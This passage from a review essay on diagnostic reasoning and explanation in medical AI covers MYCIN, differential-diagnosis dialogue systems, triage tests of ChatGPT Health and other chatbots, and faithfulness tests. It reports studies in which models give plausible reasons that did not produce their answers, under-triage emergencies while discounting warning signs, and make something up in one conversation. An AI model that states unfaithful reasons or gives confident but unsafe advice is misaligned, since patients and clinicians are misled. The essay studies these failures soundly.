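MYCIN built these answers from the rules it had run, so its rationale was faithful, whereas a language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to be. But MYCIN could not explain why a rule was true. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a later chapter on the project's history, lists this among the main causes of its inadequate answers, particularly for students who did not already know the rules. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey argued that the rules condense an underlying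 model of disease and that only this model can support them. In Toulmin's terms, MYCIN could show its data and its warrants, which were the kind of general rules Toulmin had in mind, but it had no backing for those warrants.

The WHY command began as a tool for finding programming errors. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify each question to a physician. A 1973 article by Gorry then encouraged them to go further. His group at M.I.T. had built a program for acute kidney failure that made good decisions, but he thought experts would use and improve such a program only if it could explain its decisions in terms a physician understood.

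Scott and colleagues open their chapter by stating that people are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. According to the history chapter, the value of explanation for winning physicians' acceptance "seemed immediately intuitive", and the group surveyed physicians about it only years later. Xu and colleagues' 2024 claim was therefore a working assumption of medical AI decades before anyone built a medical dialogue system on a language model.

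### A list of diseases before the reply

Xu and colleagues put a diagnostic step back, but their system learns it from data. The first of its two stages imitates a doctor's quick recognition. The system compares its summary of the patient with earlier cases and with encyclopaedia entries on diseases, and gives each disease a score:

score = (similarity of the closest earlier case with that disease + similarity of the disease's entry) ÷ 2

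If three earlier patients with reflux had similarities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and the entry on reflux had 0.5, reflux would score (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7. Only the closest case counts, so one very similar patient can be enough to put a disease on the list. The entries let the system find diseases that none of the earlier patients had.

The second stage imitates slower analysis. It reassesses the 50 best-scoring diseases using a graph, a network of linked terms that runs from body systems to organs, diseases and symptoms. For each statement about the patient, the system weights the terms in the graph, uses them to enrich the statement and then estimates the probability of each disease. The team also trained the weights directly towards a pattern chosen in advance. They therefore partly taught the system to produce the chain of terms they display for the reflux case, which complicates using that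 chain as evidence of how the system reached the diagnosis.

The system then looks up encyclopaedia passages about the remaining diseases and feeds them, with the conversation, into a text generator. The generator is again BART, trained to minimise the same loss as before. The list of diseases affects the generator's input, but training still moves its wording closer to what the doctor wrote. This is why the system's reply to the reflux patient gives no reasons even though a differential diagnosis exists.

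The team removed the parts in turn to find out which ones matter. Disease F1 in the table below measures how well the system's list of diseases matches the recorded one. It combines the share of listed diseases that are correct with the share of correct diseases that were listed. A perfect list scores 100.

| Version | Disease F1, MedDG | BLEU-1, MedDG | Disease F1, KaMed | BLEU-1, KaMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
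| Full system | 43.50 | 43.17 | 50.23 | 40.98 |
| Without the graph | 42.61 | 43.13 | 49.52 | 40.86 |
| Without the second stage | 37.01 | 43.02 | 40.26 | 40.74 |
| Without any list of diseases | – | 42.21 | – | 39.03 |

On KaMed, leaving out the second stage makes the list of diseases about ten points worse but lowers BLEU-1, an overlap score, by only 0.24. A developer who watched only BLEU-1 would barely notice that the diagnosis had deteriorated. The graph, which supplies the explanation the team displays, improves the list by less than a point on either dataset.

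The physicians' ratings for knowledge rose from 2.26 with DFMed, which makes no differential diagnosis, to 2.41 with the new system. The gain is small, and both ratings are below the middle of the scale. The physicians did not rate the reduced versions, so it is unclear whether the list of diseases caused the gain.

The follow-up system comes closer to a full diagnostic basis. A language model picks the diseases that could explain the findings, then marks each finding as supporting a disease, opposing it or irrelevant to it, which is a simple form of weighing. The team scored replies by how well their medical terms matched those in the doctor's reply. On the digestive dialogues, the score fell from 24.03 to 17.47 when they removed both the step that proposes diseases and the weighing that depends on it, but only to 23.77 when they removed just the weighing. However, doctors in these dialogues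 may seldom write down how they weighed the findings. If so, a score based on their replies could not show much benefit from weighing.

Three medical students compared the follow-up system's replies with those of DFMed and a medical language model in 100 cases, and preferred the follow-up system's replies overall. The system writes out several steps of reasoning, then the phrase "Therefore, the doctor responds", then the reply. The developers extract the reply for scoring. A patient would see the reasoning only if someone chose to display it.

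### Deciding when to stop asking

Chen and colleagues propose Chain of Diagnosis as a remedy for early answers. The method makes the reasoning part of the output. Their model summarises the symptoms, retrieves candidate diseases from a database of 9,604, and discusses how well each one fits the patient. It then gives each candidate a confidence, and the confidences add up to 1. If the highest confidence exceeds a threshold, the model names that disease. Otherwise it asks another question.

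To choose the question, the method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the confidences are spread:

H = −Σ c × log c

If three diseases have confidences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the entropy is 1.05. An answer that changed the confidences to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 would lower the entropy to 0.61. The method aims to ask the question that lowers entropy the most. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, the model would keep asking questions in the first case and name a disease in the second.

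Raising the threshold makes the model ask more questions before it gives a diagnosis. Chen and colleagues tested it on 1,148 real cases, each with three candidate diseases. Accuracy was 56.9% without questions, 61.3% with an average of 0.7 questions and 65.3% with 4.2. When the model had to choose from all 9,604 diseases, accuracy rose from 34.7% without questions to 44.2% with 3.3. They also found that the model's explanations covered more of the patient's symptoms and more of the candidate diseases than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did.

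This output shows users what the model took into account and how uncertain its conclusion was, which is more than the reply from Xu and colleagues' system shows. But like that system's cut-off of 0.8, the stopping rule does not account for how dangerous each possible condition is. With confidences of 0.905 for reflux and 0.095 for an acute heart problem, the model would name reflux and ask no further questions.

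Won and colleagues use a language model to determine when to stop asking questions, and a graph to suggest which ones to ask. Their graph links 338 diseases to symptoms, causes and risk factors taken from the decision trees in medical textbooks. At each turn, a small network picks the two most likely diseases. The system collects their symptoms, other diseases that share those symptoms, and the symptoms of those other diseases. For the reflux patient, this search could lead from reflux to the tight chest, then to heart disease, and then to pain on exertion, which would be a good thing to ask about next. The language model receives this part of the graph as plain statements and writes out its reasoning, followed by either a question or a diagnosis.

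The team tested the system on 275 patient profiles from emergency department records, with a language model playing each patient.

| System | Diagnoses found with the first choice | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 14.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the graph and the small network | 24.3% | 14.1 |
| Won and colleagues' own trained model | 25.0% | 6.9 |
| Chain of Diagnosis, adapted | 10.6% | 2.0 |

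The graph clearly helped GPT-4.1-mini, but it also made conversations much longer. The adapted Chain of Diagnosis stopped too early, a problem the original method was meant to fix. However, Won and colleagues had replaced its database with information from their own graph, so the original might have performed differently.

Even in the best version of the system, the part of the graph that it collected contained the correct disease only 56% of the time. About a quarter of the patients with a diagnosable disease had one that was not in the graph, and the main test excluded them. In a separate test on 98 such patients, the original system never found the right disease because it had no way to represent it. With "Other" added as a possible answer, the system included it among its first four choices about 90% of the time, but did somewhat worse on diseases in the graph. An "Other" entry would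 have been useful on the reflux patient's list.

Four physicians also played patients in 20 sessions and rated the system's questions, giving them 4.25 out of 5 for resemblance to a real consultation and 3.5 for necessity. They noted that the system sometimes neglected warning signs and the patient's medical history. The study did not measure whether reading the system's reasoning made them more willing to rely on its diagnosis.

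### Learning to give reasons

A model needs examples of reasoning to learn from, and doctors' recorded replies contain few. Developers usually have a stronger language model write these examples, often after showing it the answer. *Reasoning Like a Doctor* gave GPT-4 each doctor's actual reply and had it fill in the thoughts that might have led to it. The model used by He and colleagues first reasoned unaided, but if its answer differed too much from the doctor's, they gave it the doctor's reply and had it construct reasoning to match. Won and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the correct disease and instructed it to behave as though it did not know. Chen and colleagues checked each piece of reasoning against the known disease and had the model try again if it was too confident in a different one.

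This method makes it easy to produce hundreds of thousands of examples, and most of them look sound. Medical students checked 100 of GPT-4's reconstructions from each collection and judged the medical knowledge correct in about nine out of ten and the logic acceptable in about eight out of ten. But the team acknowledges that a reconstruction may differ from what the doctor actually thought. Training on such examples teaches a model to justify a conclusion that somebody has already reached. This may also make it better at reaching conclusions, which is a different skill, but a patient cannot tell from the stated reasons whether they led to the conclusion or were produced to justify it.

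Zhan and colleagues teach models to write Toulmin arguments in three steps modelled on a medical career. The model first learns to list the findings and possible diseases, as a junior doctor would. It then learns to defend its main hypothesis and argue against the others, and finally to state a conclusion with a suitable degree of certainty. To create the training examples, a stronger model writes several candidates for each part, and automated judges score them to select the best. The system works on written cases, so it cannot ask patients questions.

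The test used 897 published case reports. Zhan and colleagues' "accuracy" is the average grade for the diagnosis, converted to a 100-point scale, not the percentage of correct answers. Their "TrustScore" is the average grade for the other five parts of the argument. Language models assigned the grades for both. The results below are for one of the models Zhan and colleagues trained, which has seven billion parameters and is small by current standards.

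| Training | Accuracy | TrustScore |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses only | 31.72 | 63.74 |
| Full arguments, all at once | 30.12 | 70.78 |
| Full arguments, in three steps | 32.63 | 72.84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32.81 | 73.12 |

Training on full arguments in three steps produced much better arguments than training on diagnoses alone, but improved the diagnoses by less than one point. Training on the arguments all at once made the diagnoses slightly worse. A system can evidently learn to argue much better for its diagnoses while the diagnoses hardly improve, which is a reason for caution in taking a good argument as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

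In 50 cases, clinicians also graded the arguments without knowing which system had written them. They gave the three-step method 71.0 and reinforcement learning 61.0, although the automated judges had scored the two almost equally. The clinicians' grades confirm that the arguments improved, and suggest that automated grading can miss differences that matter to doctors.

### Trust as a measurement and as an assumption

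TrustScore measures the quality of an argument, so its name could mislead readers. Nobody in the study reported how willing they were to depend on the system. A good argument might earn trust, but that still needs testing.

*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for traditional Chinese medicine, which classifies patients by syndrome, or pattern of symptoms, rather than by disease. The screen shows the conversation beside a graph of symptoms and possible syndromes. As the patient confirms or denies symptoms, the graph changes and fewer possible syndromes remain. On more than 2,000 patient records, the system chose the recorded syndrome 47% of the time, compared with 20% for DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose model.

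The team compared consultations with and without the graph in 30 cases and reported a large improvement in "diagnostic trust". This kind of comparison is needed to test the claim about acceptance. However, one language model played the patients and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave all the ratings from a patient's point of view. Its average trust score was 2.70 out of 5 with the graph and 2.10 without, so even the better version scored below the middle of the scale. A language model can detect that a text includes more of its reasoning, but unlike a patient, it isn't worried about an illness or facing a decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study with practitioners.

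Besides being displayed, the graph influenced which questions the system asked and which syndromes it could name, so the two versions compared may have given different advice. A graph also looks equally orderly whether or not good evidence supports its links, so a patient could follow every step from symptom to syndrome and still not know if treating that syndrome helps.

| System | Who or what rated the output | Did people report their trust? |
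|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, two-stage method | Three physicians, on the replies | No |
| *Reasoning Like a Doctor* | Three medical students and GPT-4, on the replies | No |
| Chen and colleagues, Chain of Diagnosis | GPT-4 and human raters, on the completeness of the reasoning | No |
| Won and colleagues, graph-based questions | Physicians, on the questions and the simulated patients | No |
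| Zhan and colleagues, Toulmin arguments | Language models and clinicians, on the arguments | No |
| Wang and colleagues, visible graph | A language model in the role of a patient | No, only simulated |
| *DiagLink* (2026), a diagnostic assistant for doctors and patients | Physicians | Yes |

*DiagLink* is the exception because it asked physicians to rate their trust from 0 to 100 and separated cases where the system's diagnosis was correct from those where it was wrong.

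## How accurate and safe the replies are

The accuracy and safety of a system's advice vary greatly with the setting. A chatbot can name a relevant disease in nearly every written case and still leave most of its users without the right answer.

### Patients at a Boston clinic

The best evidence from real patients concerns AMIE, an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text chat. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* published their study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, in October 2026. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that the team had not trained further on medicine. After 50 conversations, the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become too slow.

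Patients who had booked an urgent appointment talked to AMIE up to five days beforehand. The system kept a running list of possible diseases and missing information, and used it to choose its questions. It then summarised what the patient had reported, invited corrections and presented a differential diagnosis to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The reflux patient did not see a differential diagnosis.

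Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's list reviewed the patient's records and decided on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 55 of 98 cases (56%), counting suggestions that were very close but not exact. The diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and among the first seven in 88. A reply that gave only the first suggestion would have missed the diagnosis for 43 patients, including 33 for whom it appeared later in the list.

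These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. Such influence could explain why agreement was somewhat higher in this group than among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed, but diseases that need a test are probably also harder to recognise from a conversation.

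Other physicians compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The doctors had more information than AMIE, since they had met the patient and often read the transcript too.

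AMIE had done even better in simulations. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that over several simulated visits its plans were no worse than those of primary care physicians, who did not outperform it in any respect. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that in a peer-reviewed study, Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians and chose tests with lower estimated costs. The Boston result is a reason not to assume that such advantages carry over to a clinic, where a plan also has to be practical.

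A physician watched every Boston conversation live, with instructions to stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice might cause harm. No physician had to stop any of the 98 conversations. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 3% of conversations with the system needed stopping, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 98.

The supervisors sometimes intervened in smaller ways. Brodeur and colleagues list three cases in the March 2026 version of the paper. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. The count in *The Lancet* is higher. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation,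 and supervisors added clinical information in five.

A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient became anxious. Showing patients a differential diagnosis that includes dangerous diseases will frighten some people who do not have them, but omitting those diseases hides what the patient most needs to have checked.

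Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there is no comparison group to show how they would have fared without it. Schaekermann (2026), one of the study's leaders, announced the publication for Google under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, but showing an improvement would require a comparison group. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that Google's parent company paid for the research.

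The clinic had also screened out emergencies before recruitment, and the team excluded mental health complaints, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm. The researchers write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study cannot show how safe the system would be on its own, because a doctor supervised every conversation.

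A larger trial in China, described in the review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, did have a comparison group. Researchers randomised 2,138 patients to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it, and the PreA users found communication easier. These outcomes don't show whether the diagnoses were correct.

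### Members of the public with a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do so without a doctor's supervision. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised study of such use, which they call the largest of its kind. Participants read medical scenarios, then decided what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot running on one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any other source, such as a search engine.

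When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in about 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in less than 44.2%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* describes these results as no better than the control group's, and The Doctor reports that people using the models were worse than the control group at identifying the condition.

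Accuracy was lower when participants used the models than when the models worked alone. It fell by about 60 percentage points for identifying the condition but only about 12 for choosing the level of care, where the models were already weak. Even if every participant had passed on all the details and followed the model exactly, more than four in ten would have chosen the wrong level of care.

The researchers read the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. They explain in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbot had often mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not notice it or had forgotten it by the end. In other cases, participants left out important details or the chatbot misunderstood them.

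This result suggests that showing more of the diagnostic basis may not be enough. Participants could often read the right disease in the chatbot's replies, but it made no difference to their answers. A reply that explained why one disease on the list needed urgent attention might have been harder to overlook, but the study could not test this because the chatbots differed in which model they used, not in how much they explained. A more knowledgeable model would not solve the problem by itself either, because these models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when given the full scenario.

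AMIE's design avoids some of these failures. It asks for the details, repeats them back to the patient and passes the conversation to a doctor, so the diagnosis does not depend on what the patient remembers.

### Emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test

ChatGPT Health missed 51.6% of emergencies in a test with no human users. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 9–11 January 2026, days after the service launched, and reported it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini with reasoning, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

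The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and gender, whether the message included a remark, such as one that someone else had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Each of these four details had two options, so every vignette had 16 forms and the full set produced 960 responses.

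The prompt asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence from 0 to 100% and one of four letters:

- A: monitor the problem at home.
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks.
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.
- D: go to the emergency department now.

The system was also told to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the correct letter for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters, so the main results concern the 480 responses to the other half.

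ChatGPT Health chose the correct letter in 66% of these. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 119 responses and less than necessary in 43. When patients could have stayed at home with a minor problem and their message contained no measurements, it recommended seeing a doctor 95% of the time.

The emergencies were the exception. Only two of the scenarios with a single correct letter called for the emergency department: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged these cases in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). During peer review, the team added four emergencies with more obvious symptoms, and ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses.

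| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Aortic dissection (tear in the aorta) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. Pooling all six emergencies would reduce the rate from 52% to 17%, but 17% would be no better an estimate for emergencies in general, because it also depends on which cases the team chose to write. The team also ran the four added emergencies on 27 January, when the service may already have been using a different version of the model.

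The evidence is narrower than the number of responses makes it look. In the published peer review file for the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer objects that varying race, gender and the other details hardly affected the results. The 960 tests were therefore not really separate. The main emergency figure comes from four texts, each in 16 slightly different forms.

In borderline cases, adding a remark that might mislead the system, such as a friend playing down the symptoms, increased departures from the usual letter from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses. About half of all departures in borderline cases were towards less urgent care. The team found no significant effect of race or gender, but there were too few missed cases to rule one out.

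The model's stated confidence did not help identify errors. It averaged 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for incorrect ones, and this small difference arose because confidence was higher on easier vignettes. Among responses to the same vignette, those with higher confidence were no more likely to be correct.

### What the asthma replies left out

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Four uses of a rescue inhaler have helped only partly. In the version with measurements, the patient takes 22 breaths a minute and has a blood oxygen saturation of 93–94%. Their peak flow, the fastest rate at which they can breathe out, is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520. The carbon dioxide pressure in their blood is 46 mmHg.

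Ramaswamy and colleagues published excerpts from five of the replies that advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five note that the patient can still speak in full sentences and is not using the neck and chest muscles that people use when they struggle to breathe. Two say the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". None of the excerpts mentions carbon dioxide.

A clinician would probably want to know the patient's carbon dioxide level before accepting the advice. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood. If the level is normal or high despite fast breathing, the patient may be tiring and no longer moving enough air. The team regards the raised level, together with the low oxygen and reduced peak flow, as a sign of impending respiratory failure. A clinician who saw only the reply would not have the number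 but would know to ask for it.

A patient would have much less basis for judging the reply. The result of 46 is barely above the usual upper limit of 45, so it looks like a trivial abnormality in a table of laboratory results. The reasons the reply gives are also true, such as that the patient can speak in full sentences, so a patient who checked them carefully might become more confident in the wrong advice.

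In Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy describes an asthma reply that advised waiting, although its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure. The published excerpts do not show this, but the peer review file does. There, Ramaswamy and colleagues quote a reply that calls the carbon dioxide "mildly elevated" and an early sign of poor ventilation, then adds that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure".

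At least one reply mentioned the warning sign and discounted it, while others may have left it out. The excerpts are too short to show how common each failure was. Carbon dioxide can explain at most 13 of the 28 asthma misses, because the other 15 replies were to the version without measurements.

If a reply mentions the raised level but dismisses it, a patient can at least ask a nurse or pharmacist whether that is right, whereas only someone who already knows the level is important can notice its omission.

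The ketoacidosis replies were easier to check. Several named the condition correctly, sometimes as "early or mild", but still recommended waiting a day or two. According to the team, even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. Many people with type 1 diabetes already know this, and a patient who looked up the name would probably find it out, so the stated diagnosis could have helped patients recognize the bad advice.

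ChatGPT Health missed this condition only when it had the measurements. In some of the published replies, it described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, which suggests that the extra data led it to understate the danger. This is only a possibility, because there were just five misses, all in one scenario.

### How much depends on the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the reported error comes from how the test was set up, since real users do not ask for a single-letter answer and real chatbots can ask questions. Ramaswamy's team, by contrast, had argued that performance with real users was unlikely to be better, because their vignettes were complete and clearly written.

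The replication tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race and the other details: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered in four formats. These used either the original wording or a version rewritten as a patient might put it, each with and without the demand to answer with a letter. Two language models then converted the free-text answers to letters.

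| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged | Asthma with measurements: sent to emergency department | Asthma, symptoms only: sent to emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

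The percentage of emergencies under-triaged ranges from 17% to 50% on the same four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes used for the original 51.6%, even though the facts in the messages are the same. None of these figures, including the original, is therefore a stable property of the models.

The misses in free text were also less alarming than they sound. All were recommendations that the judges scored as C, typically to be seen the same day. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, the models advised checking glucose and ketones at once and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so such an answer could count as under-triage.

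About 60% of all free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not yet have. These answers are useful to a patient because they state which finding would change the advice, which is part of the diagnostic basis. An answer limited to a single letter cannot include such a condition, and a one-message test ends before the patient can report the result.

An earlier experiment by the same team shows that making a model answer with a letter can strongly distort its recommendation. On the team's own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the numbers were 25 and 0, while two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The team first concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but withdrew this as a general claim after the replication,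 in which free text slightly lowered accuracy.

One part of the original finding recurred. In every format, the models usually did not send the asthma patient without measurements to the emergency department. Clinicians disagree about whether this is an error. Three had used guidelines to set the original answer, but the clinician who audited the models' answers did not think the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for this patient. The same clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled responses, from various cases, as safe. Both judgments are one person's opinion, and the sample was small.

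When given the measurements and the original prompt, however, the six models referred the asthma patient to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. The failure to act on the carbon dioxide level may therefore come from the smaller model behind the service or from how OpenAI had set the service up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cannot tell which, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region and they did not test it.

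OpenEvidence, the platform for clinicians, also did better than ChatGPT Health. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on the same vignettes in which OpenEvidence under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies. All of its misses were on versions of the vignettes without measurements.

### Psychiatric emergencies

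In March 2026, Weilnhammer's team tested fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases, which usually cannot be confirmed by a blood test. A psychiatric emergency may show only in what a person reports, and some people in crisis do not realise they are ill. The team used a language model to write 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment, and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot received every case as a single message, written as if by the patient or someone close to them. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results may not hold for models released later in 2026.

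The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. Across all levels of urgency, the chatbots were right only about 53% of the time, and in 763 of their 786 errors they recommended care that was too urgent. Some of these errors are debatable, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

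Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. A developer can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making a system more cautious, without making it better at telling cases apart. But the extra caution sends people to services they do not need, and Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that it may also erode users' trust. If people learn to ignore exaggerated warnings, they may ignore a correct one.

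The chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed, but they did the same for 95.6% of all their answers. If the misses had been as likely as other answers to get a high rating, all 23 would still have been rated high about 36% of the time. The ratings therefore do not show that the chatbots were especially sure of their mistakes. But because almost every answer is rated high, users cannot rely on the rating to spot mistakes.

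Safeguards that operate outside the reply can be unreliable too. ChatGPT Health is designed to show an alert directing people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. According to the supplement to the ChatGPT Health study, the alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses for the highest-risk group, 23 of 96 for the middle group and 2 of 32 for the lowest. In one high-risk scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none when the message also included laboratory results and vital signs. In the release from Mount Sinai, Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but "erratic" fits these figures better.

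The written reasons for the 23 missed emergencies resemble those in the asthma case. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating severely or could no longer keep themselves safe, but then justified a less urgent recommendation by citing the absence of a classic warning sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence. A clinician could object that a person can be in immediate danger without either. Correcting the system would be harder, because the stated reason may not have caused the mistake.

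## Whether the stated reasons produced the advice

A rationale is the reasons a system states for its reply, as in "I suspect reflux, because the pain burns and eased after a medicine." A large language model writes the "because" clause the same way it writes the diagnosis, by choosing likely next words. Burning pain and reflux often appear together in its training texts, so it can give this reason whether or not the burning affected its choice of disease. A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it reports what determined the reply.

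A language model generates each word using only the text before it, so reasons given after a diagnosis cannot have produced it. Reasons given before the diagnosis may have, but the patient's messages alone may have been enough for the model to reach the same diagnosis.

Nobody can tell whether a rationale is faithful just by reading it. Researchers have to intervene by changing something and observing what else changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading methods, calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" and recommends testing it with such interventions.

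### Changing a fact in the case

One exam question asks which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, explained that acetazolamide treats and prevents altitude sickness, then chose it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) then changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question. The model again wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

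The team made thousands of such edits to medical exam questions, reversing the severity of a condition, negating a symptom, or changing the patient's age or sex. For eleven models, all small by current standards, they recorded whether the written reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The top left and bottom right figures were calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

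| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The team bases its main conclusion on the 72.9%, but an unchanged answer was usually not a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither the edit nor the clinicians' joint judgement clearly ruled out the original answer. A model might also take the new fact into account but leave it out of the explanation because it makes no difference to the answer, as a doctor might with a patient's age.

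The 16.6% is harder to explain in other ways. The models ran without random variation, so the edit must have changed the answer, yet the reasoning never mentioned the edited fact. Two of the eleven models account for about half of these cases, and one of those two answered no better than guessing. The two clinicians examined 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one case, changing the patient's age or sex made the answer non-urgent for a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

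### Deleting the findings a model cites

In a related test, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again, and counted the concept as a cause if the answer changed.

In the study's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Deleting the heart defect from the case changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all six models, only 23.3% of cited concepts, and 19.2% of cited symptoms, changed the answer when deleted.

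*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on three larger commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered 100 exam questions in up to five steps and supported each step with a quotation from the question. When the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases.

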